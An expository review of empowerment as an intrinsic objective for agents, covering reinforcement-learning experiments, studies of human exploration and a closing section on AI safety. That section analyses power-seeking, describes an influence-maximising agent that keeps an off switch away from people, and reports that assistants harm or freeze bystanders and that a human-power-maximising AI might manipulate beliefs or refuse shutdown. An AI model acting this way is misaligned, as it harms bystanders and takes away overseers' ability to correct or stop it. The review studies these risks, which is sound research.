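The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and found that its exact value made little difference. Even if all the cells of an open grid score the same at long horizons, the sum is highest at the centre, which scores higher at shorter ones.

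The agents had to reach a goal cell in a grid world. For the simpler learning algorithms, the researchers trained a separate agent for every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm. For the other algorithms, they used images and picked a new goal at random in each episode.

| Learning algorithm | Effect of practising empowerment first |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Clearly faster learning |
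| Actor-critic | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| DQN | Slightly faster learning and better final results |
| PPO | No clear effect |

The researchers suggest that practising empowerment makes learning steadier, and that this helps PPO and DQN less because they already have ways to steady learning. If so, the benefit may be small for the algorithms people are most likely to use.

They also compared two ways of preparing agents with REINFORCE. Some agents learned to go to empowered states, while others learned the action probabilities that define a state's empowerment, which spread the agent across all the states it can reach. Both groups learned their tasks faster than untrained agents, but the agents that sought empowered states learned fastest. The researchers connect the spreading policy with the starting policy that Eysenbach and colleagues proved optimal. This result doesn't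 contradict the theorem, because REINFORCE differs greatly from the idealised learner in the proof.

The tasks suited the method because every cell was equally likely to be the goal, much as in the theorem of Ji and colleagues, and an agent in the middle of a room is closer, on average, to a random goal. On a $5\times5$ grid, the average distance is 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 from a corner. The researchers also calculated empowerment from full knowledge of the grid, which would have been enough to plan the shortest route to any goal. They didn't compare seeking empowerment with other ways to practise, such as curiosity or coverage. The experiment shows that seeking empowerment can help a simple learner, but not that it is the best way to prepare.

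Other recent work tests slightly different things. The achievements in Crafter came during reward-free play, so they don't show that an agent would learn a new task faster. METRA and GenDa have moved simulated robots to given places, but they also reward distance. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) uses empowerment while the agent is learning a task. The agent draws several possible actions from its task policy and favours those with more estimated influence. This improved learning on simulated walking tasks, but the experiments tested empowerment as a guide to exploration rather than as preparation for later tasks.

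### When the hypothesis holds

Learning to influence the world does not help with every later task in every world. The counterexamples of Ji and colleagues include agents that have unlimited influence but almost no advantage. Influence does prepare an agent for later tasks if the outcomes it can choose between also differ in reward, the task is still unknown or likely to change, and the agent can find the right skill without much trial and error.

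Small grid worlds with random goals meet these conditions almost by design. A robot with dozens of joints usually doesn't, because most of the differences it can produce don't matter to any task. Designers can improve its chances of meeting them by counting only its influence over a ball or a set of blocks, but then they need some idea of what the later tasks will involve.

Salge and colleagues' example of a corkscrew fits the narrower version. The corkscrew is worth owning because it is easy to keep, its owner knows when to use it, and there are likely to be bottles to open. If nobody cared whether bottles were open, it would give its owner just as much empowerment but would be useless.

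## Do people explore by seeking influence?

The corkscrew example is about people, and Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a drive for living organisms as well as machines. If the drive is that general, it should predict what people do when nobody gives them a task. Training an agent with an influence objective can't test this, because the agent, unlike a person, was designed to seek influence.

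Some of the oldest evidence comes from babies. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe experiments from the 1970s in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, babies kept turning their heads to switch on a pattern of lights long after they had begun to only glance at the lights. They smiled and cooed when their own movements had an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

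### An alchemy game

The largest study of adults uses an online game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two at a time to try to make new elements. For example, fire and earth make lava. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no reward for discoveries. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players.

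They define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements that it can help to make. "Human" scores 83, while "alien" scores 1, because it leads only to a UFO. Since players don't know the recipes in advance, Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks to stand in for common sense. From the meanings of two words, one network predicts whether the combination will work, and the other predicts what it will make. The value of combining $a$ and $b$ is then

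$$E(a,b)=p(\text{success}\mid a,b)\sum_e p(e\mid a,b)\,E(e)$$

Suppose a combination has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it makes "human", which scores 83, 40% of the time and otherwise an element that scores 5. The combination's value is $0.5\times(0.4\times83+0.6\times5)=18.1$.

The main rival model assumes that players prefer elements they have seldom used. After $T$ attempts, an element that the player has used $t_e$ times gets the value

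$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

so an unused element is worth three times as much as one the player has used eight times. Brändle and colleagues compared each combination that a player chose with a random one that the player could have chosen, and fitted a weight to each model. A positive weight means that players tended to choose the option the model values more.

Two smaller experiments used a simplified game. Tiny Alchemy, with 97 players, kept the names and pictures. Tiny Pixels, with 98 players, had the same recipes but used scrambled pictures and meaningless names.

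| Game | Weight of empowerment | Weight of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The effect disappeared in Tiny Pixels, where players couldn't guess what an element might be good for. If the recipes alone made players look as if they were seeking empowerment, the effect would have appeared there too. It therefore depends on players' knowledge of the world.

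A simpler explanation is that players want their combinations to work. A combination that fails has no empowerment, so the two explanations often predict the same choices. To separate them, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. The weight of empowerment was then 0.08, or 0.06 after they also accounted for players' habit of reusing recent elements. With millions of attempts, even effects this small can be statistically significant. The weights aren't strictly comparable with the original 0.38, because this analysis used the true recipes instead of the networks' predictions, but they suggest that much of the original effect came from players expecting their combinations to work.

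Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with high empowerment. This fits a drive for influence, but a player who has just made "human" has many obvious things left to try, which is a reason to keep playing whatever their motive.

Brändle and colleagues' measure differs greatly from channel capacity. It gives each element a fixed score, even if the player has nothing to combine it with or has already made everything it leads to. Channel capacity depends on the player's whole situation. If a player can make $n$ different new elements with the next combination, one-step empowerment is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, where the 1 stands for a failed attempt that changes nothing. Suppose that "human" opens up 83 new elements, so that its fixed score is 83 for every player. It adds about 0.9 bits of empowerment for a player who could otherwise make 100 new elements, and 4.4 bits for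 one who could otherwise make 3.

The game also can't show whether people protect the influence they have. Elements stay in the inventory permanently, so players never have to give up one set of options for another.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) test the formal definition more closely in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, the survival game, for up to 20 minutes. The players saw how the controller worked but received no goal or score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300.

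The researchers also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. NovelD rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, APT rewards it for visiting varied states, and the third reward is for the game's achievements. A fourth kind of agent acted at random. None of the agents sought empowerment, because the researchers judged that calculating it would take too much computation.

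For each person and agent, the researchers calculated three quantities after the game:

- Entropy measures how evenly the player's time was spread over different states.
- Information gain counts how new the player's behaviour was. Trying the same action in the same state $N$ times gives a total of $\log(1+N)$, so each repeat adds less.
- Empowerment is the one-step channel capacity of each state, calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and added up over all states.

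A state here consists of what the player is facing, the player's inventory, and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. The researchers left out movement. They estimated the probabilities needed to calculate empowerment from each player's experience, and assumed that an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state.

Adults who unlocked more achievements had higher values of all three quantities. Among children, overall achievement scores rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try many actions that have no effect, which is new behaviour but doesn't get them anywhere. (In the preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), they had reported the link with information gain as missing for adults too.)

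Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that varied experience may guide exploration early on, with control becoming more useful later. But the way they calculate the two quantities could produce this pattern by itself. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while total empowerment is a sum over states. Suppose a player finds ten new states in every episode, visits all of them equally often and has 1 bit of influence in each:

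| Episodes played | States found | Entropy | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
| 5 | 50 | 5.6 bits | 50 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 20 | 200 | 7.6 bits | 200 bits |

This player never changes strategy and has no more control in the last state than in the first. The same arithmetic would also explain the study's finding that empowerment rises more steeply among players with high entropy. Lidayan and colleagues also saw the levelling-off in every group, including agents whose reward stayed the same. Average empowerment per state would be a better sign of growing control.

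The rule for untried actions adds to the problem. Suppose a player tries one action in a new state, nothing happens, and the calculation spreads the result of every other action over 1,000 states. Because the tried action's result is treated as certain, it is easy to tell apart from that spread, so the state scores 0.99 bits even though the player has found no way to affect anything. Small samples can also make chance look like control. If two actions each produce one of the same two results at random, like a coin toss, and the player tries each action once, they'll seem to do different things half the time.

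The correlation with achievements also follows partly from how the state is defined. Many achievements change the inventory, which is part of the state, so a player who makes more tools will pass through more states.

The study provides better evidence about how much people and agents explore. Adults scored higher than the NovelD and APT agents on every measure of exploration, even though the adults took a few thousand actions and the agents took a million. But the adults already knew about things like axes and trees, so their higher scores don't show that they had a better objective. The study didn't include an agent that maximises influence. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trained one in Crafter, but had no human players to compare it with.

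### Choosing between machines

Yiu and colleagues directly varied how much control people had over an outcome. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. Putting a star into a slot produced another star. The first machine's star was always the same size, the second's matched the size of the slot, and the third's was a random size.

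Yiu and colleagues call the first machine controllable because its result is reliable. But measured by information, it gives a person no influence over the star's size, since every slot does the same thing. The random machine gives none either. Only the second machine gives any, and a person who uses its slots equally often has $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits of influence.

After watching all three, the participants chose one to keep for "work", to make new things, and one to play with. (Some of these percentages follow from the paper's test statistics, which also show that a printed figure of 66.7% should be 6.7%.)

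| Machine | Influence over size | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Random size | 0 | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Both groups preferred the machine with influence for work, where being able to choose the size is useful. For play, which is closer to behaviour without a task, adults still preferred influence, but less strongly, and children showed no preference. The children's even split is evidence against influence being the main thing they look for in play, though it could also mean that some of them were guessing.

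Before choosing which machines to keep, the participants had to make things they hadn't seen the machines produce. When asked for an extra small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults used the right slot on the right machine. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let people control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size. These results show that people can recognise which part of the world responds to them, and ignore a part that changes by chance. But the experimenters had told them what to make, so the results don't show that they wanted control for its own sake.

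Yiu and colleagues also argue that learning causes and gaining empowerment go together, because knowing a cause means knowing what would happen if one changed it. They write that an accurate model of the world necessarily increases empowerment, which seems too strong. Someone who discovers that a lever does nothing has a better model but no more influence. Learning a cause increases influence only if the person can act on it or use it to choose better actions. The two are still linked closely enough to be hard to separate in experiments, since a child who presses every button may want to control the toy or to find out how it works.

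### From what people do to what they want

A skilled player gains influence regardless of their goal. In Crafter, someone who wants to survive, build something pretty or see the whole map will need tools, and tools increase what a player can do. Influence will therefore correlate with progress even if no player values influence itself.

The same behaviour can come from wanting influence or from wanting something that influence helps one get, and both game studies contain examples. In Crafter, the NovelD agents ended with more empowerment than the children, although their reward was for novelty. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the agents cared more about influence than the children did. In Tiny Alchemy, paid players earned 10 cents for each new element, so they had a financial reason to make elements that led to others. Their weight for empowerment was 0.30, close to the unpaid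 players' 0.38.

People also set themselves goals. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves, such as "I need meat!" A child who says this is probably hungry in the game, and gains influence over the inventory as a side effect of getting food. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who expressed goals more often unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, and talking about goals may not have caused the progress. Brändle and colleagues accept that self-chosen goals might also explain behaviour in their game. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues favour another explanation, novelty, in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

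An experiment could separate these motives by changing influence while keeping the outcomes the same. Suppose three machines each light up in one of four colours. On the first, each of four buttons gives a different colour. The second replays the colours that another person chose on the first, whichever button the participant presses. The third always shows the participant's favourite colour. The experimenter explains all this at the start, so that skill and curiosity about the rules matter less, and then lets participants use whichever machine they like, without pay.

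| What the person wants | Choosing machine or replay | Choosing machine or favourite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Choosing machine | Choosing machine |
| Favourite colour | Choosing machine | No preference |
| Varied colours | No preference | Choosing machine |
| To learn how the machines work | No lasting preference | No lasting preference |

A person who wants both variety and a favourite colour would also pick the first machine twice. To rule this out, the experimenter could use colours between which the person has no preference. The experimenter could also make the first machine less attractive, perhaps with a longer wait, to measure how much people value the influence. If they value it as channel capacity measures it, they should accept a longer wait for 16 colours than for 4, but increasing the number of buttons from 4 to 16 should not make them wait longer if the buttons still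 produce only 4 colours.

The experiments with babies made the most important comparison, between an effect the babies caused and the same effect without their control. The babies' smiles are therefore better evidence that people enjoy influence than any correlation from the games. But enjoying control over a mobile doesn't show that people choose the situations that offer the most control across a whole game or a whole life.

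Researchers could also learn more from the existing game data by simulating players with known motives other than empowerment, such as collecting achievements or seeking novelty. The simulated players would need as much knowledge of the game as people have. If the analysis found a drive for empowerment in them too, finding one in people would be weak evidence that people seek empowerment.

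## Is an agent that maximises its own influence safe?

The agents described so far acted mostly in grids, games and simulated arenas, where they could do little harm. The safety concern is about a more capable agent with the same objective, in a world it shares with people. The argument has four steps:

1. Influence is useful for most goals, so even an agent that doesn't value it has a reason to acquire it.
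2. An agent trained to maximise influence seeks it for its own sake, so finishing a task gives it no reason to stop.
3. Resources, survival and freedom from interference all increase an agent's influence.
4. In a shared world, some of that influence comes at other people's expense.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats power roughly as the number of options an agent has, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". It is mainly about systems that gain power in ways their designers didn't intend. Designers who give an agent an influence objective do intend it to seek options, though they may not foresee which ones it will find.

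### What the experiments support

The second step follows from the objective. For example, Catenacci Volpi and Polani's agent stopped at the entrance to a tunnel instead of going on to its goal.

Experiments in small simulated worlds also support the link between maximising influence and both gathering resources and surviving. Agents fetched keys, and none died in about 50 trials with spreading lava. In Crafter they gathered materials, although the designers had chosen to measure influence over the inventory.

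None of these experiments included an off switch, but the theory predicts that the agent would resist being switched off. In the earlier open-floor example, the agent can reach 13 cells within two steps, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment. If there is a 50% chance that a person will switch it off before it moves, its choice has no effect half the time, and its empowerment falls to 1.85 bits. Disabling the switch beforehand would restore the other 1.85 bits. But if only the agent could use the switch, being off would count as a fourteenth outcome and raise its empowerment to 3.81 bits. The objective therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the switch away from people rather than get rid of it.

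An agent will act on this only if its model of the world includes the person and the switch, and if its horizon extends to the moment when the person might use the switch. The influence it can gain is also limited. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, empowerment can't exceed $10\log_2 5=23.2$ bits, however much money or computing power the agent has. But an agent that acts by writing text or code has so many possible actions that the limit is too high to offer much reassurance.

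The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Tristan Shah and colleagues' joined pendulums produced both domination and cooperation, depending on the strength of the motors. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They accept that seeking empowerment brings a drive for self-preservation, but argue that a vulnerable agent with a long horizon also has a reason to protect others, because cooperation opens up more futures than any agent could reach alone. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments. It also implies that an agent would have less reason to protect people if it no longer needed their help.

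### Is influence useful for most goals?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first step a precise form. They define an agent's POWER in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, and $V^*_R$ is the highest expected total of discounted reward any policy can earn under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent receives that reward whatever it does. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

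Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of $k$ states and stay there. Its POWER is then the average value of the best of $k$ random numbers, which is $k/(k+1)$:

| States the agent can choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

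An agent that seeks influence only as a means to another goal can usually find a nearly optimal option among 16, so another thousand would help it little. An agent that maximises empowerment gains one bit every time its number of options doubles, so in this example it has a much stronger reason to keep accumulating them.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about which behaviour is best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states. The "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward does best to stay on in the other 18.

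The general proof relies on symmetry. Swapping some states with others must turn every future available after the action with fewer options into one available after the action with more. Whenever a reward function favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards in the same way produces one that favours the action with more. The action with more options is therefore best for at least half of the rearrangements of the rewards, leaving ties aside. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that more symmetries make the tendency stronger. It proves the three-quarters figure for a small world with four such final states, and suggests that dying at once in Pac-Man may be best for only one reward function in a million.

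These results depend on treating every rearrangement of the rewards as equally important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad power-seeking. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry. Turner and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

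Seeking POWER isn't always the best plan, even in these idealised worlds. Suppose one path leads directly to a place where the agent can settle in state A or B. Another leads to a junction, where it can settle in C or go on to that same place. The junction has more POWER (0.75 versus 0.67). But two times out of three, the best state is A or B, and the agent would reach it sooner by the direct path.

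### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Two buildings each have two lobbies and two rooms. In the first building, each lobby leads to a different room. In the second, each lobby leads to both rooms. An agent starts outside, walks into a lobby and then into a room, where it stays.

In both buildings, the agent can be in either of two lobbies after one step and either of two rooms after two, so it has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But in the second building it can choose the lobby and the room independently, so it can collect the better reward each time. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, its POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

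Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue that POWER captures control better. They also point out that in some worlds, empowerment keeps alternating as the horizon gets longer and never settles on one value. They accept that counting whole paths instead of final states might fix such cases. Directed information counts whole paths, and it gives the second building 2 bits and the first 1.

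POWER also has a problem, because it assumes the agent always finds the best policy. Someone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the policies an agent would actually find. Under this version, an agent becomes more powerful as it learns, even if nothing else in the world changes.

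### Penalising influence

If influence is dangerous, a designer could subtract it from the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, considers this as a way to prevent side effects. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, it would be safer if it didn't put itself in a position to cause great damage. A penalty on empowerment would discourage this.

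Amodei and colleagues explain why this wouldn't quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how much difference its actions make:

| Situation | Empowerment | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| A button that cuts power to a million homes | 1 bit | Enormous |
| A light switch | 1 bit | Almost none |
| Someone writes down 100 of the agent's actions, each chosen from five | 232 bits | Almost none |

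A penalty in bits would therefore do far more to keep the agent away from the person with the notebook than from the button.

Penalising influence can also encourage destruction. While a vase is intact, an agent that can reach it can choose whether to break it, which gives the agent 1 bit of influence. Breaking the vase removes that choice and so reduces the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to break it. The agent has the same reason to press the button if nobody can restore the power afterwards.

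Amodei and colleagues still consider the idea worth exploring, because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence. A related proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), would limit an AI's overall effect on the world instead of its options. Such an AI might make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells but do nothing disruptive. This addresses the scale of the harm directly, but the designer has to define impact and still allow enough of it for the AI to be useful.

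### Maximising a person's influence instead

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed three heuristics based on empowerment in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). One of them has the robot keep a person's empowerment high. The robot doesn't have to understand language or work out what the person wants.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a method for training assistants by adding a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. True empowerment takes too long to compute, so the method instead simulates random behaviour and measures how varied the final states are. In a user study, it helped people control a simulated vehicle remotely. It also avoided some failures of assistants that try to infer a person's goal and get it wrong. A weakness of the substitute measure is that chance can also make final states vary, even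 if the person has no control over them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, uses contrastive learning to measure the influence of the person's real behaviour. The assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(A^H_t;S_+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $A^H_t$ is the person's action and $S_+$ is a later state. This is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time. The method did better than earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles, and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

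Myers and colleagues prove that over a long enough horizon, this quantity sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real preferences are much more concentrated, and Ji and colleagues show that influence can then be worth very little.

Effective empowerment is also low when a person's choices are predictable, so an assistant could increase its score by steering people towards decisions they haven't made up their minds about. Maximising potential empowerment would avoid this problem, but people often give up options on purpose. A person who promises to look after a friend's dog for a month has fewer options afterwards, so an assistant that maximises options has a reason to discourage the promise.

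Getting the sign of the objective wrong would be worse. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which an agent that maximised a player's empowerment helped the player, while one that minimised it became an adversary.

### Helping one person can harm another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when someone else is present. In their $5\times5$ grid worlds, an assistant moves boxes to help a user, while a bystander pursues goals of their own. The assistant's reward takes no account of the bystander. A layout counts as disempowering if the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acts at random. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each type of assistant and compared two objectives:

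| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's influence | Infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there.

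The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because if even a tiny loss counts as harm, an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed it would score about 50%. Comparing the objectives gives better evidence. When the assistant could move any box, with or without freezing, maximising the user's influence harmed the bystander in far fewer layouts than serving the user's goal did.

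Freezing makes the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements get in the user's way. The other assistant has less reason to freeze them, because its estimate of the user's influence assumes that the bystander moves at random. If so, the bystander is protected partly because the estimate is crude. A more accurate estimate might reflect that a frozen bystander interferes less with the user, which would give the assistant a reason to freeze them.

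The researchers also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where maximising the user's influence alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence increased in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

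### Influence over things nobody cares about

An assistant can also fail the person it is meant to help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, proves this with an example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. The assistant can either let them pursue it, or block all four goals and give them a board with seven switches.

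With the board, the person can flip any one of the switches or do nothing at each step, which gives eight options per step, or 9 bits over three steps. If the assistant allows the goals instead, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the board, even though the person then can't reach any of the goals. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

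One possible fix is to count only influence that has something to do with the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal, $G$, and the path that events take, $\xi$:

$$I(G;\xi\mid s)$$

The board scores zero on this measure, and the helpful assistant scores 2 bits. But goal revelation measures how well an observer could identify the person's goal, not whether the person achieves it. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and a machine delivers the requested drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that the machine delivers the other drink instead, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but nobody gets the drink they want.

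### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure whether people can get what they want. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ might have, they estimate $C_h^g$, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The person's power is then

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

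They recommend $\zeta=2$, which favours reliable options. A person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has $\log_2(4\times0.5^2)=0$ bits. The board with seven switches and the miswired drinks machine add nothing to this score, because they don't help anyone reach a goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high score on this measure guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment measured over whole paths. The reverse doesn't hold, so neither empowerment nor goal revelation guarantees that people can reach their goals. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the state with the highest empowerment was also the one with the highest goal revelation only 58% of the time, even though none of the environments had useless switches or swapped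 wires.

The new measure also addresses the problem of bystanders. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a number that sets how much weight goes to the people with the least power. With $\xi=1$, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total is only 0.91, although a simple sum would treat the two cases as equal. If one person's power falls from 3 bits to 2, no increase in the other's can make up for it. (The formula needs a fixed group of people, because adding anyone with finite power lowers the total.)

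A designer using the measure has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself. They suggest using a related quantity for monitoring instead, which compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. Researchers can estimate this quantity from records of real use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training on it, because a system rewarded according to the measurement could distort it.

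So far, the evidence for the goal-based objective comes mainly from theory and simple examples. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises it to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. But *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which studies an earlier version, reports that such an AI might also manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. It would do so only when it calculated that this would increase total human power, and the paper leaves open whether that would be undesirable. If the AI's model of people is wrong, its calculation will be too, and people might be unable to switch the AI off to correct it.
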